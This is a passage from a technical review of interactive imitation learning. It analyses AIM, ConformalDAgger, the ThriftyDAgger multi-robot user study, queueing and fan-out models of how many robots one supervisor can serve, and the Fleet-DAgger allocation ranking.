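Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over all possible next actions a′, and γ is 0.99. If the score is +1 at the roadblock, the target is 0.99 one step earlier and about 0.90 ten steps earlier, so the robot can ask before it makes the mistake. ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate also spreads backwards in time, but it uses the action the robot would take next, whereas AIM uses the highest-scoring one. A state could therefore get a high score in AIM because a mistake is possible there, even if the robot wouldn't make it.

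The robot asks for help when G(s, aᵣ) exceeds a threshold β. AIM sets β to the (1 − δ) quantile of the current scores for the stored states in which the robot has acted. Cai and colleagues chose δ = 0.05 to balance safety during training against the burden of takeovers. The robot gets control back once its action is within ε of the supervisor's, where ε is the average squared difference between their actions on the supervisor's data.

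### Tests with programs as supervisors

In the main test, a simulated car had to reach its destination through heavy traffic and around obstacles. Each policy learned on 50 maps and then drove alone on 50 others. A second test used MiniGrid, a grid world in which the robot has to find and open a series of doors. The supervisors were programs rather than people. Each method could use at most 2,000 steps of the supervisor's attention. Every step counted for HG-DAgger, because the supervisor was always watching, but for the robot-gated methods only the steps in which the supervisor acted counted.

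| Method | MetaDrive success | Supervisor actions / all training steps | MiniGrid success | Supervisor actions / all training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.33 | 2,000 / 2,000 | 0.01 | 2,000 / 2,000 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.61 | 900 / 2,000 | 0.20 | 200 / 2,000 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 0.60 | 2,000 / 3,600 | 0.38 | 2,000 / 5,600 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.58 | 2,000 / 9,500 | 0.42 | 2,000 / 7,400 |
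| AIM | 0.82 | 1,900 / 7,700 | 0.63 | 400 / 4,400 |
| The supervisor itself | 0.84 | | 0.78 | |

The success rates are averages over five training runs, using the best version of the policy from each. In MetaDrive, AIM's policy was almost as good as its supervisor. The gap between AIM and ThriftyDAgger is several times the spread between runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Cai and colleagues claim that AIM improves on ThriftyDAgger by 40% in learning efficiency and in how much the supervisor has to take over. The MetaDrive totals support the claim about learning more strongly than the claim about takeovers. AIM's success rate was 41% higher in relative terms, with about the same amount of help. The supervisor was in control for 24% of all steps with AIM and 21% with ThriftyDAgger. In MiniGrid, AIM also needed far less help, with the supervisor in control for 9% of steps against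 27%.

A further experiment suggests that AIM's requests came at useful moments. Cai and colleagues trained new policies from scratch using only the supervisor actions that AIM had requested. These policies did about as well as ones trained on data from PVP, a human-gated method whose supervisor watched throughout.

The temporal-difference loss seems essential. Without it, success in MetaDrive fell from 0.82 to 0.57, about the same as ThriftyDAgger's. Another version, which used the labels as rewards instead of direct targets for the score, reached 0.61. So predicting the supervisor's disagreement was not enough by itself, and much of AIM's advantage probably came from asking for help early.

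Cai and colleagues may not have compared AIM with the complete ThriftyDAgger algorithm. They describe earlier methods as returning control when the robot's and supervisor's actions are similar enough, and they used the same threshold for all three robot-gated methods. ThriftyDAgger originally also required the risk to fall below its median, which made its interventions long. If Cai and colleagues left this condition out, they compared only the two methods' rules for requesting help.

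Cai and colleagues also don't report how many times control switched between the robot and the supervisor. If the robot in MetaDrive asked for help at 5% of its own 5,800 steps, it made about 290 requests, each followed by six or seven supervisor actions. With a switching delay of 20 timesteps, the handovers alone would take 5,800 timesteps, three times as long as the supervisor's actions. The supervisor in the experiments was a program, which has no switching delay and answers immediately, so the experiments don't show what would happen to a robot that had to wait. They used only one robot, and the paper leaves human supervisors and several robots at once to future work.

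### Whether requests can fall

AIM's threshold β is a quantile of the robot's own scores, like ThriftyDAgger's thresholds, so about 5% of the stored states exceed it however good the policy is. Cai and colleagues say AIM asks for less help as the policy improves because the average score falls towards −1, but β also falls as the scores do.

Requests for help did fall in one demonstration, on a simple road with traffic cones, a single roadblock and no other cars. After 2,000 steps, AIM asked only near the cones and the roadblock. After 3,000 it no longer asked at the roadblock, and after 4,000 it didn't ask at all, while ThriftyDAgger was still asking near both the cones and the roadblock.

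The stored states may explain this. They include places that the robot reached only as a novice, such as the edge of the road, where its policy may still be poor. If these old states have the highest scores, they keep β high, and the robot's scores rarely exceed it in the places it goes now. This effect fades as the robot stores more states. For example, 300 such states make up more than 5% of the total only until the robot has stored 6,000. After that, β drops into the range of scores for ordinary driving, and the requests return. The robot in the main MetaDrive test acted for only about 5,800 steps, so a longer run might look different.

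Interventions can also become shorter as the robot learns to agree with the supervisor, which would reduce the supervisor's workload even if the rate of requests stayed constant. A fixed threshold, such as asking whenever the score is above 0, would more directly allow the rate to fall, but the published ablations didn't include one.

### Whether people step in this way

In AIM's opening episodes, the simulated supervisor took over whenever its action differed enough from the robot's, which is the rule AIM assumes. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied when real people step in. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot in three manipulation tasks and took over when they chose. The researchers trained a reference policy for each task and used it to rate the robot's actions. People tended to intervene when the robot's progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding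 steps. Relative to the best available action, the robot's action was about equally good whether or not they intervened.

Teegavarapu and colleagues then ranked six learning algorithms by how well they did with different simulated supervisors. A simulated supervisor that reacted to stalled progress gave exactly the same ranking as real people, while one that reacted to poor individual actions gave a less similar ranking. The perfect match may not hold up elsewhere, because they tuned the progress-based supervisor on data from real people and had only eight participants.

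They judged actions by their value, whereas AIM measures how far they are from the supervisor's, so this isn't a direct test of AIM's rule. But distance may be an even worse guide, because the participants' corrections sometimes followed a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the other side. AIM would then push the robot's action towards +1, although both actions might be fine.

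*Reward-DAgger* uses a rule closer to what these participants did. Its robot asks for help when estimated progress drops sharply within 75 steps or shows no upward trend over 225 steps. The thresholds stay fixed as the policy improves, so a competent robot can stop asking. But the robot asks only after something has gone wrong, and it may repeat a failed grasp for several seconds first. AIM's score is meant to give earlier warning, but *Reward-DAgger* doesn't compare its method with AIM.

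### ConformalDAgger: learning from occasional corrections

Supervisors can also change their minds about how to do a task. A robot that learned the old way may then be wrong even in a familiar state where all the copies of its policy agree. To address this, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) introduce ConformalDAgger in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*. It updates the robot's uncertainty during an episode each time the supervisor provides an action.

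The method puts an interval around the robot's proposed action and adjusts its width so that, over time, the interval contains the supervisor's action a chosen share of the time. If the supervisor's action falls outside, that counts as a miss. The difficulty is that the robot sees the supervisor's action only at some timesteps. Zhao and colleagues call their solution intermittent quantile tracking. In simplified form, if q is the distance from the robot's action to the edge of the interval, the update is

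qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + (γ / p)(errₜ − α)

when the supervisor provides an action at step t, and q stays the same otherwise. Here errₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, α is the target miss rate, γ is a step size, and p is the probability of receiving the supervisor's action at that step. (The full method allows γ and p to vary and keeps separate upper and lower distances for each part of the action.)

With α = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and p = 0.2, a miss widens the interval by 0.045 on each side and a hit narrows it by 0.005. The interval is therefore stable with one miss for every nine hits. The robot sees a fifth of the supervisor's actions, so dividing by p counts each one five times as much to compensate for the missing labels.

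The robot asks for help when the overall size of the interval exceeds a fixed threshold τ. Requests can therefore stop when the robot's predictions are good and become more frequent when they are not. But the supervisor cannot set a budget for requests, so nothing limits how often the robot asks.

### What the coverage guarantee means

Zhao and colleagues prove a bound on how far the miss rate can be from its target. With a constant step size and a constant p, it becomes

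| miss rate over T steps − α | ≤ B / (γT) + 1 / (pT)

where B is the largest possible prediction error. The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as T grows, whatever the sequence of states and supervisor actions. With B = 1, γ = 0.1 and p = 0.2, it is 0.15 after 100 steps and 0.0015 after 10,000. For a target of 10%, the miss rate could thus be as high as 25% after 100 steps. This matters because episodes in the simulated experiments lasted at most 100 steps and the interval started afresh in each one. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are finite while the guarantee is about the long run.

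The paper states that the bound holds for every run, which is too strong. With γ = B and p = 0.5, the bound after ten steps is 0.3. But one run in 1,024 receives no supervisor actions in that time, so its interval never changes and could miss every time. The proof averages over the random arrival of the supervisor's actions, so the bound holds only for the miss rate averaged in the same way.

The guarantee also assumes that the robot knows p and that, given what the robot observes, the supervisor's decision to step in is independent of whether the interval misses. A person who steps in because the robot is about to make a mistake may violate the independence assumption. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by having the supervisor provide actions at random times.

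Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only how often the supervisor's action falls inside the interval, not physical safety. The robot carries out its own action, at the centre of the interval. An arm could stay within the interval and still hit something if the interval is wide or the clearance is small. The guarantee also allows misses to cluster. In a test on Amazon share prices, where the algorithm saw one true price in ten, one forecasting model's intervals contained 90.2% of the true prices, close to the 90% target, but the longest run of consecutive misses averaged about 29 steps. A robot could be badly wrong for that long at the most dangerous point of a task and still meet its overall target.

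### Experiments with a supervisor who changes strategy

In simulation, a robot arm learned to carry a cup to a goal, and the programmed supervisor later switched to a different goal. Before the switch, the supervisor provided actions at about 20% of timesteps, nearly all of them unprompted. That share rose to about 60% with ConformalDAgger and 30% with EnsembleDAgger in the first episode after the switch. ConformalDAgger's later policies also followed the new goal more closely. Its miss rate peaked at 40% and settled at about 20%, twice the 10% target that Zhao and colleagues used in their other tests. EnsembleDAgger's miss rate peaked at 100% and settled at about 40%.

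When the supervisor kept the same goal, the methods performed similarly. ConformalDAgger was also no better than EnsembleDAgger when the robot's starting position changed instead. Its advantage is therefore mainly in detecting that the supervisor's goal has changed, which is a narrower problem than detecting that the robot is about to fail.

How often the robot asks also depends on τ. Zhao and colleagues set it to 0.06 in simulation so that the robot would ask only occasionally before the switch. At 0.03, the robot asked 70–80% of the time even in the first episode. At 0.18 or more, it could fail to ask at all and depend on the supervisor's unprompted actions.

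ConformalDAgger was also tested on a real arm that wiped a line off a whiteboard. A person gave 50 demonstrations with straight strokes and then switched to a zigzag. ConformalDAgger asked for much more help after the change, while EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger asked for only slightly more. Its retrained policy also produced a clearer zigzag than theirs. This was a visual comparison without success rates, so it is fairly weak evidence about how much the policy improved.

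ConformalDAgger would demand a lot of a supervisor's time in a fleet because it needs the supervisor to provide actions even when no robot has asked for help. In the whiteboard test, each episode began with an interval too small to trigger a request, and the interval could grow only when the supervisor provided an action, so the interface prompted the supervisor at random, with a 20% chance at each point. If every robot in a fleet needed the supervisor for 20% of its timesteps, five robots would take up all of one person's time before any of them asked for help.

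Zhao and colleagues also assume that the supervisor always responds to a request. If the supervisor is busy with another robot, the interval does not change, and the algorithm has no rule for what the waiting robot should do.

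## One person and three robots: a user study and its queue

In one experiment in the ThriftyDAgger paper, the supervisor could be busy when a robot asked for help. Hoque and colleagues compared four methods by having ten people each look after three simulated robots. In most sessions, the person also played a card game. The study's step counts also let us work out how long the robots waited and estimate how many robots one person could have served.

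### The set-up

The participants were seven men and three women aged 18 to 37, some with no background in robotics or AI. After practising the game and the controls, each did four 350-timestep sessions in random order, one with each of SafeDAgger, LazyDAgger, ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger. The robots worked in parallel on the ring-and-peg task from the paper's main simulation, starting from a policy cloned from 30 demonstrations. To shorten the sessions, Hoque and colleagues doubled the size of every movement. This made the task easier, so they also added a little random noise.

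In the three robot-gated sessions, participants played Concentration, turning over face-down cards to find matching pairs. The game stood in for work that needs continual focus, such as writing a paper. When a robot asked for help, a chime sounded, and the participant stopped playing, switched screens and steered the robot from the keyboard until it no longer needed help. Any robot that asked in the meantime joined a first-come, first-served queue, and the participant helped every robot in the queue before returning to the game. In the HG-DAgger session, participants had no card game. They watched all three robots and took over when they thought doing so would lead to the most completed tasks.

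At each timestep, every robot under its own control took one action, and the participant took one action with the robot they were helping. Suppose the first robot asks for help at step 100 and needs 23 steps of it, and the second asks at step 110. The second robot waits 13 steps, until step 123, while the third carries on with its task.

### Results for the robots and the people

| Average per session | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
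|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed by the three robots | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Card pairs found | no game | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |
| Interventions | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Supervisor actions | 198.0 | 234.1 | 219.5 | 179.4 |
| Robot actions | 834.4 | 700.7 | 719.2 | 793.2 |
| Idle time per robot, in timesteps | not given | 38.4 | 37.1 | 25.8 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 80% more tasks than with LazyDAgger or HG-DAgger, and participants found 58% more card pairs than with LazyDAgger. Ten people is a small sample, but the gap of about four tasks is large compared with the variation of around two tasks between participants. Idle times varied by about 20 steps between participants, though, so the 11-step difference between ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger could easily be due to chance.

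ThriftyDAgger also needed fewer supervisor actions per completed task, about 20 compared with 39 for HG-DAgger, 43 for LazyDAgger and 78 for SafeDAgger. In the one-robot experiment, it had needed about twice as many per success as LazyDAgger. Its interventions were now shorter, at 23 actions instead of 49, while LazyDAgger's grew from 12 to 22. Larger movements should shorten both. LazyDAgger returns control only when the person's action is close to the robot's, so inexperienced supervisors may have kept control for longer, but the paper doesn't test this. ThriftyDAgger's advantage in supervisor effort therefore seems to depend on the version of the task and perhaps on who is supervising.

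The card game measures how much free time participants had. Spare attention is hard to observe directly, so Olsen and Goodrich recommend in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* giving the person a second task and counting how much of it gets done. Hoque and colleagues also timed the sessions. Participants had about 260 seconds away from the robots with ThriftyDAgger, 194 with LazyDAgger and 165 with SafeDAgger. They found 7.6 pairs per free minute with ThriftyDAgger and 6.4 or 6.5 with the other two, so most of the improvement in the game came from having more time to play. Interruptions may have mattered less, since participants played about as fast with SafeDAgger as with LazyDAgger despite intervening twice as often.

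But the interruptions did annoy people. After all four sessions, participants rated their mental demand and frustration from 1 to 5, using questions from the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. Both ratings were similar for ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger and higher for SafeDAgger and HG-DAgger. With SafeDAgger, participants felt that the robots kept asking for help in nearly the same situation. With HG-DAgger, they found it cumbersome to track three robots at once.

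HG-DAgger's result is the clearest evidence in the paper against human-gated supervision of several robots. An expert using it to watch one robot had rescued every training episode. Participants using it to watch three robots gave them their full attention, but completed little more than half as many tasks as they did with ThriftyDAgger, when they were also playing cards. The participants had far less practice than the expert, though, so the study doesn't show how well an expert would do with three robots.

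### How long the robots waited

Three robots over 350 timesteps make 1,050 robot-steps. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots took 793.2 actions on their own and the participants took 179.4. This leaves 77.4 robot-steps without any action, or 25.8 per robot, which is exactly the idle time in the paper. The same subtraction gives exactly 37.1 for LazyDAgger and 38.4 for SafeDAgger. Idle time here therefore means waiting only, not the help itself, and a robot in the queue stood still until the participant reached it. (For HG-DAgger, the subtraction leaves about 18 robot-steps that the paper doesn't explain.)

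Dividing the idle robot-steps by the number of interventions gives a mean wait per request of 9.8 steps with ThriftyDAgger, 11.1 with LazyDAgger and 5.2 with SafeDAgger. SafeDAgger's robots had the shortest waits because the interventions ahead of them in the queue lasted only about 11 steps each. But they asked for help so often that they had the most idle time overall.

These waits probably do not include the participant's reaction time. If the simulator paused for the supervisor as it did in the one-robot experiment, a robot that asked for help while the participant was playing cards lost no timesteps, however long the participant took to switch screens. In that case, robots waited only while the participant was helping another robot.

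Waiting doesn't explain the differences in completed tasks. The robots were moving 93% of the time with ThriftyDAgger and 89% with LazyDAgger, including the time when a person steered them. If LazyDAgger's robots had never waited and had otherwise succeeded at the same rate, they would have completed 5.7 tasks instead of 5.1. HG-DAgger's robots spent the most time moving but completed no more tasks than LazyDAgger's. With three robots, getting help at useful moments and with lasting effect mattered much more than getting it quickly.

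### A queue with a fixed number of robots

The standard queueing model for this situation is usually called the machine-repair model. A fixed number of machines run independently and break down from time to time, and one repairer fixes them in the order they failed. Sztrik (2016) derives the formulas in *Basic Queueing Theory*, where the model is an example of a finite-source queue. The number of sources matters because a robot that is waiting or getting help can't make another request, so new requests arrive more slowly as the queue grows. This doesn't happen in a shop with a practically unlimited supply of customers.

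Let n be the number of robots, A the average number of steps a robot works before it asks for help, and S the average number of steps of help. The ratio r = S/A compares the two. In the model, the numbers of steps vary randomly around these averages, following an exponential distribution. With three robots, the probability that the supervisor is free is

P₀ = 1 / (1 + 3r + 6r² + 6r³).

The four terms in the brackets are the relative likelihoods that zero, one, two or three robots need help. When all three are working, requests arrive at a rate of 3/A. When any robot needs help, the supervisor finishes interventions at a rate of 1/S. In the long run, the number of robots needing help goes from zero to one as often as it goes from one to zero, so one robot needing help is 3r times as likely as none. Only two robots can then still ask, so two needing help is 2r times as likely as one. By the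 same reasoning, three needing help is r times as likely as two. For n robots, the terms are n!/(n − k)! × rᵏ, with k running from 0 to n.

The other quantities follow from P₀:

- The supervisor's utilisation, the share of time spent helping, is U = 1 − P₀.
- The average number of robots waiting is Q = n − U(1 + 1/r).
- The mean wait is W = S(n/U − 1 − 1/r).

The ThriftyDAgger paper does not include this calculation, but it reports the averages needed for it. The robots took 793.2 actions over 7.9 interventions, so A is 100.4 steps. The participants took 179.4 actions, so S is 22.7 steps and r is 0.226. The four terms are then 1, 0.68, 0.31 and 0.07, which add up to 2.05. The supervisor is free 49% of the time. Exactly two robots need help 15% of the time, which leaves one waiting, and all three need help 3% of the time, which leaves two waiting. The average number waiting is about 0.22.

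In the study, participants helped robots for 179.4 of the 350 steps, or 51%, and an average of 0.22 robots were waiting. The agreement is very close, but it counts as only one success for the model. Once A and S are known, the mean wait determines both the utilisation and the number of robots waiting. The real test is whether the model predicts the wait, and it can be repeated for the other two methods:

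| | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot steps between interventions (A) | 31.7 | 71.9 | 100.4 |
| Steps of help per intervention (S) | 10.6 | 22.0 | 22.7 |
| Supervisor's utilisation | 67% | 63% | 51% |
| Mean wait in the study | 5.2 | 11.1 | 9.8 |
| Mean wait in the model | 6.2 | 12.0 | 9.6 |

The model predicts waits to within 2% for ThriftyDAgger, but its predictions are 8% too long for LazyDAgger and 20% too long for SafeDAgger. Two of its assumptions could explain this. First, the formulas describe a system that has been running for a long time, but each session began with an empty queue and lasted only a few requests per robot. Second, real interventions may vary less in length than the model assumes. Sztrik (2001), in *Finite-Source Queueing Systems and their Applications*, compared several distributions of repair times and found that waits are longer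 when repair times are highly variable than when they are similar.

Waits also vary widely around the average of ten steps. In the model, 64% of requests get an immediate answer, while the other 36% arrive when the supervisor is busy and wait an average of 27 steps. About one request in 18 waits more than 50 steps, a seventh of a session. If a robot cannot safely stand still, these long waits matter more than the average.

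### Neglect time and fan-out

Well before ThriftyDAgger, researchers had studied how many robots one person could direct. Olsen and Goodrich define a robot's neglect time as how long a person can ignore it before its performance falls below an acceptable level. They compare this with the interaction effort, which is roughly the time needed to give it new instructions. The number of robots a person can operate at once is the fan-out. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, write it as

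fan-out = 1 + neglect time / interaction time.

While one robot works unattended, the person can help as many others as its neglect time allows. With ThriftyDAgger's averages, the formula gives 1 + 100.4/22.7 = 5.4, where the 1 stands for the unattended robot. Only four full interventions of about 23 steps fit into about 100 steps, so one person could handle five robots with perfect timing. The formula gives 4.3 for LazyDAgger and 4.0 for SafeDAgger.

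The same formula appears in queueing theory as the saturation number of a single-repairer system, which Sztrik's 2001 lecture slides give as 1 plus the mean running time divided by the mean repair time. If every robot worked for exactly A steps and every intervention took exactly S steps, the person could serve up to this many robots without any of them waiting. When the times are random, some robots wait even when there are well below this number, as happened in the study with only three.

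The formula assumes that one robot's performance doesn't affect another's. Crandall and colleagues extend the idea to teams of different robots. A team is feasible only if each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to attend to the others. One robot that needs constant attention can therefore make a team unmanageable, even if the average neglect time is long.

Using the time between requests as the neglect time is convenient but risky, because the original definition depends on how well the robot is actually performing, while a robot-gated system relies on the robot's own estimate. A robot that never asks for help would appear to have an unlimited fan-out, even if it failed every time. Olsen and Goodrich similarly warn that halving a robot's speed may double its neglect time but makes it take longer to reach its goal.

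Neglect time can also be misleading when people don't trust the robot. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, first measured it by placing simulated robots at random in a world of trees and rocks and timing how long they kept making progress. These times were consistently too high because real users often redirected a robot before it got stuck. They therefore switched to activity time, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives the next command. They define fan-out as activity time divided by interaction time. A robot in the ThriftyDAgger study also moved while the person steered it, so its activity time was 100.4 + 22.7 steps and its fan-out was again 5.4.

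The result depends heavily on the details of the task. In the one-robot experiment, where the supervisor was in control 42% of the time, ThriftyDAgger's fan-out was only 2.4. The robots in the user study took larger steps and needed help less of the time.

### Three kinds of waiting

Fan-out leaves out the time robots wait because the person is busy or hasn't noticed them. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) divides a vehicle's waiting time into three parts. Interaction waiting lasts from when the person turns to the vehicle until they have worked out and sent a solution. Queue waiting happens while the person is dealing with another vehicle. Waiting due to lost situation awareness happens when the vehicle needs attention and the person doesn't realise it.

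Cummings and Mitchell measured all three kinds of wait in a simulation in which 12 people each supervised four military aircraft. The aircraft flew themselves, but the operators had to replan routes when the situation changed and, with most versions of the software, arm and fire the weapons. Each person did one session with 7 events that required replanning and one with 13. Interaction waits averaged 82 seconds, queue waits 35 seconds and waits from lost awareness 264 seconds. Lost awareness caused 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

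These figures are rough, because only three people used each of the four versions of the software and the waits varied greatly. Cummings and Mitchell also inferred lost awareness from inactivity, so someone who was thinking about a problem without touching the controls may have counted as unaware. But the result suggests that a person who has to notice problems unaided can lose far more time by noticing them late than through queues. One version of the software made this worse by highlighting future periods of high workload and suggesting changes to the schedule. Operators spent so much time on the suggestions that they overlooked aircraft that needed help immediately.

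To allow for waiting, Cummings and Mitchell add it to the interaction time in the fan-out formula:

fan-out = 1 + neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time).

Here, waiting time covers only waits caused by the queue and by lost awareness, since interaction time already includes the first kind of wait. With data from the harder session, including these waits lowered the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The estimate is meant as an upper limit, not a prediction.

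The change makes good sense for lost awareness, because the person isn't helping any vehicle during that time. It makes less sense for queues, because while one robot waits, the person is helping another, and the formula already counts that help as interaction time. Queue waiting also depends on the number of robots, so a wait measured with one fleet size does not carry over to another. ThriftyDAgger's wait of 9.8 steps with three robots gives a revised fan-out of 4.1, which implies that one person could supervise four robots. But with four robots, the queue model predicts a wait of 16.6 steps, which lowers the revised fan-out to 3.6.

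Of the three kinds of waiting, the ThriftyDAgger study directly reports only waiting in the queue. It measured how long people spent helping, about two seconds per action, but did not separate thinking from steering. Olsen and Wood split interaction time into choosing a robot, recalling what it was doing, solving its problem and giving the command, and suggest that giving the command is only a minor part. In the ThriftyDAgger study, the queue chose the robot and the chime announced the request, which would have saved people time in choosing a robot.

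The chime also removes most of the waiting caused by lost awareness when a robot asks for help. If a robot is in trouble and doesn't ask, it gets no help, and the study counts its useless movements as ordinary robot actions. The same thing happened in the human-gated sessions whenever a participant overlooked a struggling robot. HG-DAgger's robots took the most actions on their own but completed only 5.1 tasks, so unnoticed trouble may have been common, but the study didn't measure it for any of the four methods.

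### More robots for the same person

The queue model can also estimate what would happen if the participants had looked after more of ThriftyDAgger's robots. The following figures use the same averages of 100.4 steps of work and 22.7 steps of help:

| Robots | Supervisor's utilisation | Robots waiting | Mean wait in steps | Robots moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 51% | 0.22 | 10 | 2.8 |
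| 5 | 76% | 0.86 | 26 | 4.1 |
| 6 | 85% | 1.4 | 37 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 95% | 2.8 | 67 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 99% | 4.6 | 106 | 5.4 |

Up to about five robots, most of each additional robot's time is useful. Beyond that, a growing share of it is spent waiting in the queue. A sixth robot adds about as much waiting as movement, while going from eight robots to ten adds 1.8 waiting robots and only 0.2 moving ones. With ten, a robot waits longer for help than it works between requests. Olsen and Wood expect the same pattern, which they call the fan-out plateau. A team gets more done as it gains robots until the person's attention is used up, and further robots may even do harm if they still need attention.

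A person would probably struggle before the queue became overloaded. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the model, an operator reaches that level between four and five robots. Participants in the SafeDAgger sessions were already steering robots 73% of the time with only three, measured in clock time rather than timesteps.

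The estimates for larger fleets rest on several assumptions that the study doesn't test:

- Each robot asks for help independently of the others. A shared cause, such as a power cut that confuses many robotaxis at once, would produce a much longer queue.
- The lengths of work and help are random and follow the exponential distribution. This matters less in large fleets. In Sztrik's 2001 comparison, with a slightly higher ratio of repair time to running time, the distribution no longer affected waits once there were 12 or more machines.
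- The supervisor doesn't tire or slow down. Olsen and Wood expect interaction time to grow with the number of robots, because the person has more robots to monitor and more situations to recall.
- Switching takes no time.

To relax the last assumption, suppose the supervisor needs ten steps, or 15 to 20 seconds at the study's pace, to reach each robot and understand its situation. Each intervention then occupies the supervisor for about 33 steps instead of 23. With three robots, the mean wait in the queue rises from 10 steps to 19. The robot then stands still for another ten steps while the supervisor gets ready, so the time before help begins nearly triples, to about 29 steps. The supervisor saturates at 4.1 robots instead of 5.4.

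Sharing supervisors reduces waiting. If two people each look after their own three robots, an average of 0.43 robots are waiting across both groups. If they look after all six together, the average falls to 0.19, and the mean wait falls from about 10 steps to 4. Each person works at the same speed, but a robot no longer waits for one person while the other is free. Sztrik's slides describe this advantage of pooling as well known. Pooling requires each person to be able to help any robot, including ones they haven't been following.

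A lower intervention budget would also shorten the queue. ThriftyDAgger's robots made 7.9 requests in 793.2 actions, or 1.0%, which matches the budget Hoque and colleagues used in the main simulation. Since the algorithm sets its thresholds to keep this rate roughly constant, the budget largely determines the time between requests. At 0.5%, the robots would work for about 200 steps between requests, and the saturation point would rise to 9.8 robots if interventions stayed the same length. But the robots would have to handle alone about half of the situations in which they now ask for help, and the queue model can't predict how often they would fail.

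The model also leaves out learning. In the Fleet-DAgger paper, Hoque and colleagues note that most research on human–robot teams and queues assumes fixed robot policies. When robots learn from the help, each intervention can also change how often the whole fleet needs help later, so the order of the queue matters in a way the formulas don't capture. In the model, if all robots have the same average times and the supervisor can't tell in advance which interventions will be short, serving them in a different order changes who waits but not the mean wait. The case for replacing first come, first served therefore depends on how the waiting robots differ, such as in how much harm a delay would do or how much the fleet would learn from helping each one.

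## Fleet-DAgger: ranking a hundred robots for ten supervisors

Fleet-DAgger assigns supervisors to robots by rank instead of first come, first served. At every timestep it gives each robot a priority score and sends free supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. Hoque and colleagues proposed it in 2022, along with a formal statement of the problem, which they call interactive fleet learning, and a simulation benchmark for testing different rankings. Fleet-DAgger is a family of algorithms that differ mainly in how they compute the score.

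### The formal problem

The fleet has N robots and M supervisors, with M much smaller than N. The robots do the same task in separate places, such as different bins on an assembly line, and don't cooperate. They all run the same policy, so a correction to one robot can improve the whole fleet.

In some states, a robot has failed and can't continue, for example because it is stuck at the side of the road or its hardware is damaged. Only a supervisor can end the failure, with a hard reset that takes a fixed number of timesteps, tᵣ, and returns the robot to a starting state. If the robot hasn't failed, the supervisor controls it, choosing one action per timestep.

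The allocation rule takes the states of all the robots, the current policy, the previous assignments, and the type and duration of each ongoing intervention. From these it produces a matrix of 0s and 1s with a row for each robot and a column for each supervisor. A 1 in row i and column j means supervisor j is helping robot i. No row or column can contain more than one 1, because each robot has at most one supervisor and each supervisor helps one robot at a time.

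The supervisors' steering actions become training data, but hard resets don't, because a reset isn't an action the robot could take. A failed robot stays idle until a supervisor resets it, so an allocation rule has to balance getting robots working again against teaching the fleet through steering.

### The C.U.R. ranking

The ranking that Hoque and colleagues favour is called C.U.R., for constraint, uncertainty and risk. It helps robots in this order:

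1. Robots that have failed and need a hard reset.
2. Robots whose novelty is above a threshold. (The "uncertainty" in the name is the usual novelty estimate.)
3. Robots whose risk is above a threshold, which is 0.5 in the simulations.

All other robots have a priority of zero and get no help, even if a supervisor is free.

Risk here means the estimated probability that a robot will need a hard reset. ThriftyDAgger instead used the estimated probability of not completing the task, which would also count a robot that was safe but too slow to finish. The network that estimates risk needs examples of failure, so Hoque and colleagues ran a cloned policy for about 20,000 steps in each of three simulated tasks, which produced 376, 63 and 47 failures. Because failures were so rare, the researchers sampled them more heavily, making them a quarter of each training batch.

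Fleet-DAgger also sets a minimum time, tₜ, that a supervisor must steer a robot before leaving it. Without this minimum, small changes in the scores could send supervisors back and forth between robots.

### One timestep with five robots

Suppose five robots share two supervisors, Ana and Ben. Steering lasts at least five timesteps, a reset takes five, and the novelty threshold is 0.05.

| Robot | Situation | Novelty | Risk | Under C.U.R. |
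|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failed, standing idle | – | – | Ben starts a reset |
| 2 | Ana has steered it for 3 steps | 0.02 | 0.10 | Ana continues |
| 3 | Running its own policy | 0.09 | 0.30 | Continues alone |
| 4 | Running its own policy | 0.03 | 0.70 | Continues alone |
| 5 | Ben has steered it for 6 steps | 0.06 | 0.20 | Continues alone |

The algorithm first keeps every intervention that hasn't reached its minimum length, so Ana stays with robot 2 although it no longer needs her. Ben's intervention on robot 5 has passed the minimum, so he can be reassigned, and robot 5 is ranked with the others. The ranking is robot 1 (failed), robot 3 (novelty 0.09), robot 5 (novelty 0.06) and robot 4 (risk 0.70). Ben goes to robot 1 because it ranks highest, and robot 5 gets control back even though its novelty is still above the threshold.

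Two timesteps later, Ana is free. If nothing has changed, she goes to robot 3. But if robot 4 has failed by then, it moves from last place to first and Ana has to reset it. C.U.R. ranks robots that have failed above robots that are likely to fail, so when supervisors are scarce, a robot at risk may get help only after it has failed.

Hoque and colleagues compared C.U.R. with four other rules:

- Behaviour cloning gives hard resets only. Nobody steers, so the policy never improves.
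- Random allocation gives every robot a random score at each timestep and sets scores below a threshold to zero.
- Fleet-EnsembleDAgger helps robots with high novelty first and failed robots last.
- Fleet-ThriftyDAgger combines novelty and the estimated chance of not reaching the goal into a single score. It also leaves failed robots until last.

In the example, Fleet-EnsembleDAgger would send Ben to robot 3 and leave robot 1 idle.

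### What robots do without a supervisor

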